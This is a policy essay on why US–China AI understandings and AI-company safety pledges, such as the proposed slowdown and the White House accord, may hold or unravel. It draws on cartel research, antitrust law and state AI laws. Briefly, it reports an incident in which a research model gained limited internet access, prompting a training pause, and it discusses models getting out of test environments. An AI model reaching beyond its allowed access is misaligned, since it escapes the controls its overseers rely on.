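A rival can see almost no trace of human involvement in a military decision. The same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets, and a software update can switch it from one mode to the other. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in which militaries would keep a sealed record of each use of force and deposit a digital fingerprint of it with an outside body. If someone later questioned a strike, the military could produce the record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This would expose a forged record, but not an operator who approved every target the software suggested.

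If neither side can ever detect cheating, a promise holds only when neither gains by cheating. The narrow version of the Shenzhen understanding may hold, because presidents and generals want to decide for themselves whether to start a major operation. The broad version probably won't, because in air defense or a battle between drone swarms, the side that waits for a person to decide may lose, and each military will suspect the other of not waiting.

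### How much should a deal promise?

In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extreme danger, proposed a binding agreement with strict verification. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, track chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and his colleagues argue that verification is essential because the parties don't trust each other, but they admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

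Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants much less for now. Under his "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two would share warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Talks would also let each side judge whether the other understands the risks, which doesn't require believing its promises.

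Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends regular meetings between technical experts, with no bargaining, and postponing red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

A third group thinks the other side would exploit almost any deal. In Washington, they fear that China would use talks to delay export controls while it catches up. The disputed 2015 understanding on commercial hacking is a reason to take this fear seriously. Some Chinese commentators have a similar worry about the United States. According to Asia Times, they say Washington asked for the talks because it was afraid of losing the AI race.

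Either side would gain little by cheating on the current understandings. Neither has committed to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, and the November rule is evidence that talking to China did not stop Washington from tightening chip controls. Cheating would be a greater risk if the two sides shared detailed test methods, since a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. The risk would be greatest under a real limit on AI development, because a secret violation might bring a decisive lead.

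Sheehan's approach is the most likely of the three to last because it contains almost no promises to break, but it may not reduce the danger enough. If the main risk comes from each country hurrying to stay ahead of the other, both might prefer to slow down together, yet neither would do so alone. Parallel safety work does nothing to solve this commitment problem. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, in which case a stronger agreement would depend on better verification.

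### Can Track 2 dialogues help a deal last?

Researchers and former officials from the two countries already meet in several unofficial forums, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and they keep their places when a president leaves office. If they have spent years working out what "AI incident" means in both languages, a new administration can use their definitions instead of starting again.

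When experts from both countries meet, they can also keep a record that the officials did not. IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organizers of such meetings, recommends keeping confidential who said what, but also suggests publishing a summary afterwards. This would be particularly useful for an oral understanding. The experts could list the military decisions they think the Shenzhen understanding covers, and their governments could adopt the list, correct it or ignore it.

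Unofficial and official talks are already hard to tell apart. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a US–China Track 2 dialogue on AI, has been sounding out Chinese counterparts about American proposals, according to Chen. If he does this with the government's authority, he is working in a backchannel. That makes him more useful to the current negotiators but could make him less useful after they leave, because the next administration may see him as the last one's messenger.

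Track 2 dialogues have clear limits. They continued while official AI talks were suspended between 2024 and 2026, but as far as anyone can tell, they did not bring officials back any sooner. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political and that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions. She also warns that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet and worry that taking part could make it harder for them to travel. If the governments want outsiders to remember what the two sides agreed, they will have to let those outsiders keep talking when relations are bad.

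## What could unravel an understanding between AI companies?

Companies that build advanced AI have made their own promises about its risks, some long before Trump and Xi discussed the subject. On September 12, 2026, the heads of four rival companies publicly backed a slowdown in AI development. Six days later, paying customers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement. The companies can break any agreement the four men made, and the men owe each other nothing if they only voiced similar opinions.

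### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signers included Chinese developers. Each company promised to publish a policy by February 2025 setting out which risks from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. By late 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed only 12 companies with such a policy.

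Each company sets its own limits and can loosen them, and two have changed their policies in ways the commitment problem predicts. OpenAI's April 2025 policy said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards fell short, partly because it thought stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on.

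The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This agreement is the clearest case of a promise between AI companies, but it doesn't limit what any of them builds.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep up. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam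 Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded in agreement the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They announced no common text, dates or limits.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and it provides for internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

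The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, but face no penalty for missing the deadline. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for board reviews.

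Another group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate," but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| Promise | Who made it | What kind of promise it is |
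|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 20 companies | Joint public pledge; each company sets its own limits |
| Frontier Model Forum information-sharing (March 2025) | The forum's members | Agreement between companies |
| Call for a slowdown (September 2026) | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind | Parallel statements |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Voluntary agreement with the government |
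| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI; not the US, China, Google or Meta | Joint declaration |

There is no public evidence of a secret pact behind the call for a slowdown. As Huamani describes it, the lawsuit relies on Amodei's essay, the other men's replies, and a July statement in which employees of several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

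### What ends a cartel

Cartels provide the closest evidence on quiet deals between competitors. Their members agree to raise prices or limit output. Each could earn more by secretly breaking the agreement, and no court will enforce it. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's review of the research, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found that cartels lasted about five years on average, but few ended around that point. Many collapsed within a year, and many others survived for more than ten.

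Cheating ended some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow concluded that cartels had more trouble with new producers entering the market and with adjusting their terms when conditions changed. New technology can cause both problems by letting outsiders undercut the cartel and by giving a member with lower costs a reason to demand a larger share. Levenstein's study of the American bromine industry before the First World War found that the mild price wars were punishments for suspected cheating, while the severe ones were fights over how to divide the profits.

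In a 2011 study of about 80 modern international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that those with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, though they were probably already in trouble when they retaliated. The study covers only cartels that the authorities caught. Others may have lasted longer in secret or failed so quickly that nobody noticed.

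An agreement to slow AI would face the two most serious problems at once, since new developers keep appearing and the technology changes within months. Companies would also struggle to divide the burden, because a slowdown tends to preserve the current ranking, so the company in second place will want looser terms than the leader. If the second-place company then makes a breakthrough, it will want to renegotiate.

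One European cartel limited technology instead of prices. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings about cleaning diesel car exhaust and agreed not to compete to clean it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Rivals can evidently hold back a technology together for years, but restraint suited all the carmakers, whereas a company that delays its best AI model may give up a great deal of revenue.

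### How a safety pact differs from price-fixing

Companies fix prices because they can't profitably raise them alone, but a company may slow AI development alone if it fears the risks enough. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safety pact whose members share such fears could survive some cheating, whereas a price-fixing cartel has no similar reason to continue once the profits disappear.

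A safety pact might fail completely if one company outside it builds the system that the members were afraid of. A price-fixing cartel, by contrast, can tolerate a few small competitors and still make money.

Cheating on an AI agreement is harder to detect than cheating in a cartel. Cartel members can watch prices and market shares, but an AI company can train a model for months without telling anyone and use it internally before releasing it. Slow detection makes cheating more tempting, especially if a secretly trained model can help build the next one. An agreement about releases would therefore be much easier to police than one about training.

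The most useful difference between a safety pact and a price-fixing cartel is that the pact doesn't have to be secret. Its members can publish the terms, hire inspectors and ask for a law that binds everyone.

### Why antitrust law makes a quiet pact weaker

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, even if the agreement is unwritten. Companies that merely behave alike have not broken the law, so the September lawsuit depends on whether the four executives made an agreement. The plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object if each company slows down by itself or asks the government for regulation.

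Good intentions are not a reliable defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society said that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court held that a defendant can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Companies that agreed to slow an AI race would have to make a similar argument.

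This legal risk is a particular problem for a quiet pact. The members would be afraid to write down the terms or let an auditor see them, because either would create evidence. Each would also worry that another might confess, since the US Justice Department can spare the first company that reports a cartel from criminal charges.

That worry can end a pact that everyone likes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret pact is worth 20 points a year to each of four companies, and a company loses 100 points if another confesses first. If a company thinks each of the other three has a 5% chance of confessing this year, there is a 14% chance that at least one will. Its expected loss is 14 points, less than the 20 it gains, so it stays in. If it trusts the others less and puts the chance at 10% each, its expected loss rises to 27 points, and it should confess before they do, even though the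 pact is still worth 20 points and the penalty is still 100.

Amodei accepted in September that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult, and suggested that the government mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, but the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion, but his position probably makes it matter to companies considering a quiet pact. Some critics on the left are also suspicious,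 and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on AI companies jointly slowing their releases (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted the agencies to give guidance. For example, a company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The agencies had made planning harder in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

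Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust exemption suggests. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, although Roll Call reports that Congress has held up its long-term renewal. Sharing warnings is therefore much safer legally than agreeing to delay a product, so companies have the strongest reason to avoid making the most restrictive agreements in private.

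### Companies outside the deal

Microsoft, Amazon and China's AI companies are not among the six companies in the White House accord. They are excluded factions, meaning they can affect the outcome but had no part in the deal. They can damage it just by continuing their AI work, even if they don't oppose it.

Suppose the companies that sign a slowdown agreement are nine months ahead of the best outsider and then advance at half their usual speed. If the outsider keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year and a half. The signers would probably abandon the agreement well before then. But if the outsider makes progress partly by copying the leaders, as American officials say some Chinese companies do, it will slow down too, and the lead will last longer.

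Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with American export controls, which would hold back Chinese developers while the signers waited. That makes the companies' pact depend on a government policy they don't control.

Open-weight models are a separate problem because nobody can recall them once they are released, and people who have never heard of the pact can modify them. A slowdown among the leading companies could still delay the most capable models, but it couldn't limit what people do with the open-weight models already available.

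### Investors, boards and staff

Investors lose money if a company waits and its competitors don't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slowdown. He doubts that any company can reliably act against its own commercial interests.

Anthropic's dual-class share structure gives it some protection from that pressure. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board, and that the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders could complain about a slowdown or sell their shares, but they couldn't vote it down. The structure also leaves the decision to a few people. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company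 for 90 days.

A board that wants to slow down also needs its employees' support. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The dispute was not simply about safety, but it showed that a board can do little when the people who build the product are willing to leave.

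Staff can also push the other way. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the July statement, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Amodei says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but companies do compete hard for researchers.

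Employees who believe in a pact are the most likely to expose a breach. A company can hide a training run from its competitors much more easily than from the engineers who run it. Keeping the pact secret weakens this protection, because employees can't report a breach of an agreement they don't know about.

The September call depends on four executives who have said little about what they would do if one of the others resigned, was fired or changed his mind. A successor would inherit only public remarks. The White House accord is slightly sturdier because the companies signed it. An auditor's contract or an internal safety team should also survive a change of chief executive, though a new chief executive could cut the team's budget, as presidents hostile to a peace agreement have cut its funding.

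### When is a company supposed to slow down?

Amodei wrote in September of limiting "the rate of unchecked AI progress", but companies would need a way to measure that rate to tell whether anyone had exceeded the limit. They could use computing power, test scores, or the share of research that AI does, but each measure would favor someone. A limit on computing power, for instance, would favor a company with unusually efficient methods.

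The companies' proposals for regulation have the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan from OpenAI and found that it specified the override of other rules in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. An outsider can't tell from the document whether a company left such things open because they are hard to define or because a vague threshold is easy to stay under.

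Without a definition of when to slow down, the companies are likely to disagree first about whether that time has come. One company will treat a test result as a warning sign, while another will consider it a glitch. The one that wants to continue can keep going without breaking its word, and the one that stops will feel cheated. A company that signs a pact and then interprets every threshold in its own favor behaves much like one of Stedman's inside spoilers, except that it doesn't use violence.

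A modest but precise rule would be easier to keep. Companies could agree to report, within say three days, any incident in which a model gets out of its test environment. The rule would not directly slow anyone down, but it would give the companies a shared record to argue from when someone proposes a slowdown.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

A law could solve much of the companies' commitment problem. It would bind all American developers at once and let regulators punish any that cheated, and it wouldn't need an antitrust exemption. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced work. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before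 using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company that would otherwise produce a new generation every six months would then take eight or nine months. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an established company was trying to get the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In September, rivals' chief executives had quickly endorsed the idea of slowing down, which then had no terms attached.

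Research on cartels gives the charge some support. Levenstein and Suslow found that keeping out new competitors is one of a cartel's hardest tasks, and that some cartels have managed it with a government's help. Anthropic also has a leading position to protect.

But the charge fits some parts of the proposal better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so they would burden small developers most. Legislators can exempt them, as an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act did for companies with revenues below $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A waiting period, by contrast, restrains whoever has the strongest model and gives everyone else time to catch up, so it would be odd for a leading company to ask for one if it only wanted to stay ahead.

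Amodei's motives may well be mixed, but legislators don't need to settle that. They can ask whether each rule would still reduce the danger if Anthropic gained nothing from it.

Congress had done little by the end of November. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and their leaders want a bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Even if Congress passes a bill, Trump could veto it.

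### Can auditors and state laws act as guarantors?

An auditor that a company chooses and pays fails Walter's test for a believable guarantor, because it has no stake in the outcome and no power to punish a breach. It can find and report a breach, but the company can end the contract.

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. He is right that evaluators can't replace a regulator, but he undervalues what they can do without one. Monitors who can only report can still reassure rivals that nobody is cheating. To provide that reassurance, the evaluators would need access to training as well as finished models, and permission to tell the other companies or the public what they find.

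The White House accord will soon provide some evidence. Hiring an auditor by December 31 is cheap, quick and easy to announce, so most of the six companies will probably do it. Whom they hire, what the auditors may look at, and whether anyone publishes a critical finding will be more informative. The administration could act as the guarantor, but it has attached no penalties to the accord, and its officials are openly suspicious of the companies' wish to slow down.

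State laws do have penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of the Seoul pledge into a legal duty by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies with annual revenues above $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and could face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

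A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue, so it won't deter one that expects to gain a decisive lead by cheating. Public reports and protected whistleblowers are probably more useful, because they shorten the time a breach stays hidden. But a company that released a model earlier than it had privately agreed to would break no state law, so state officials couldn't enforce the agreement.

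A bipartisan federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, might replace this system by licensing independent organizations to judge whether each large developer's safety framework is adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it the most promising proposal in Congress so far. A licensed verifier would be a better guarantor than a hired auditor because it would answer to the government as well as to its client. But according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Congress could remove the states' protections before anyone knows whether the new verifiers will stand up to the companies they inspect.
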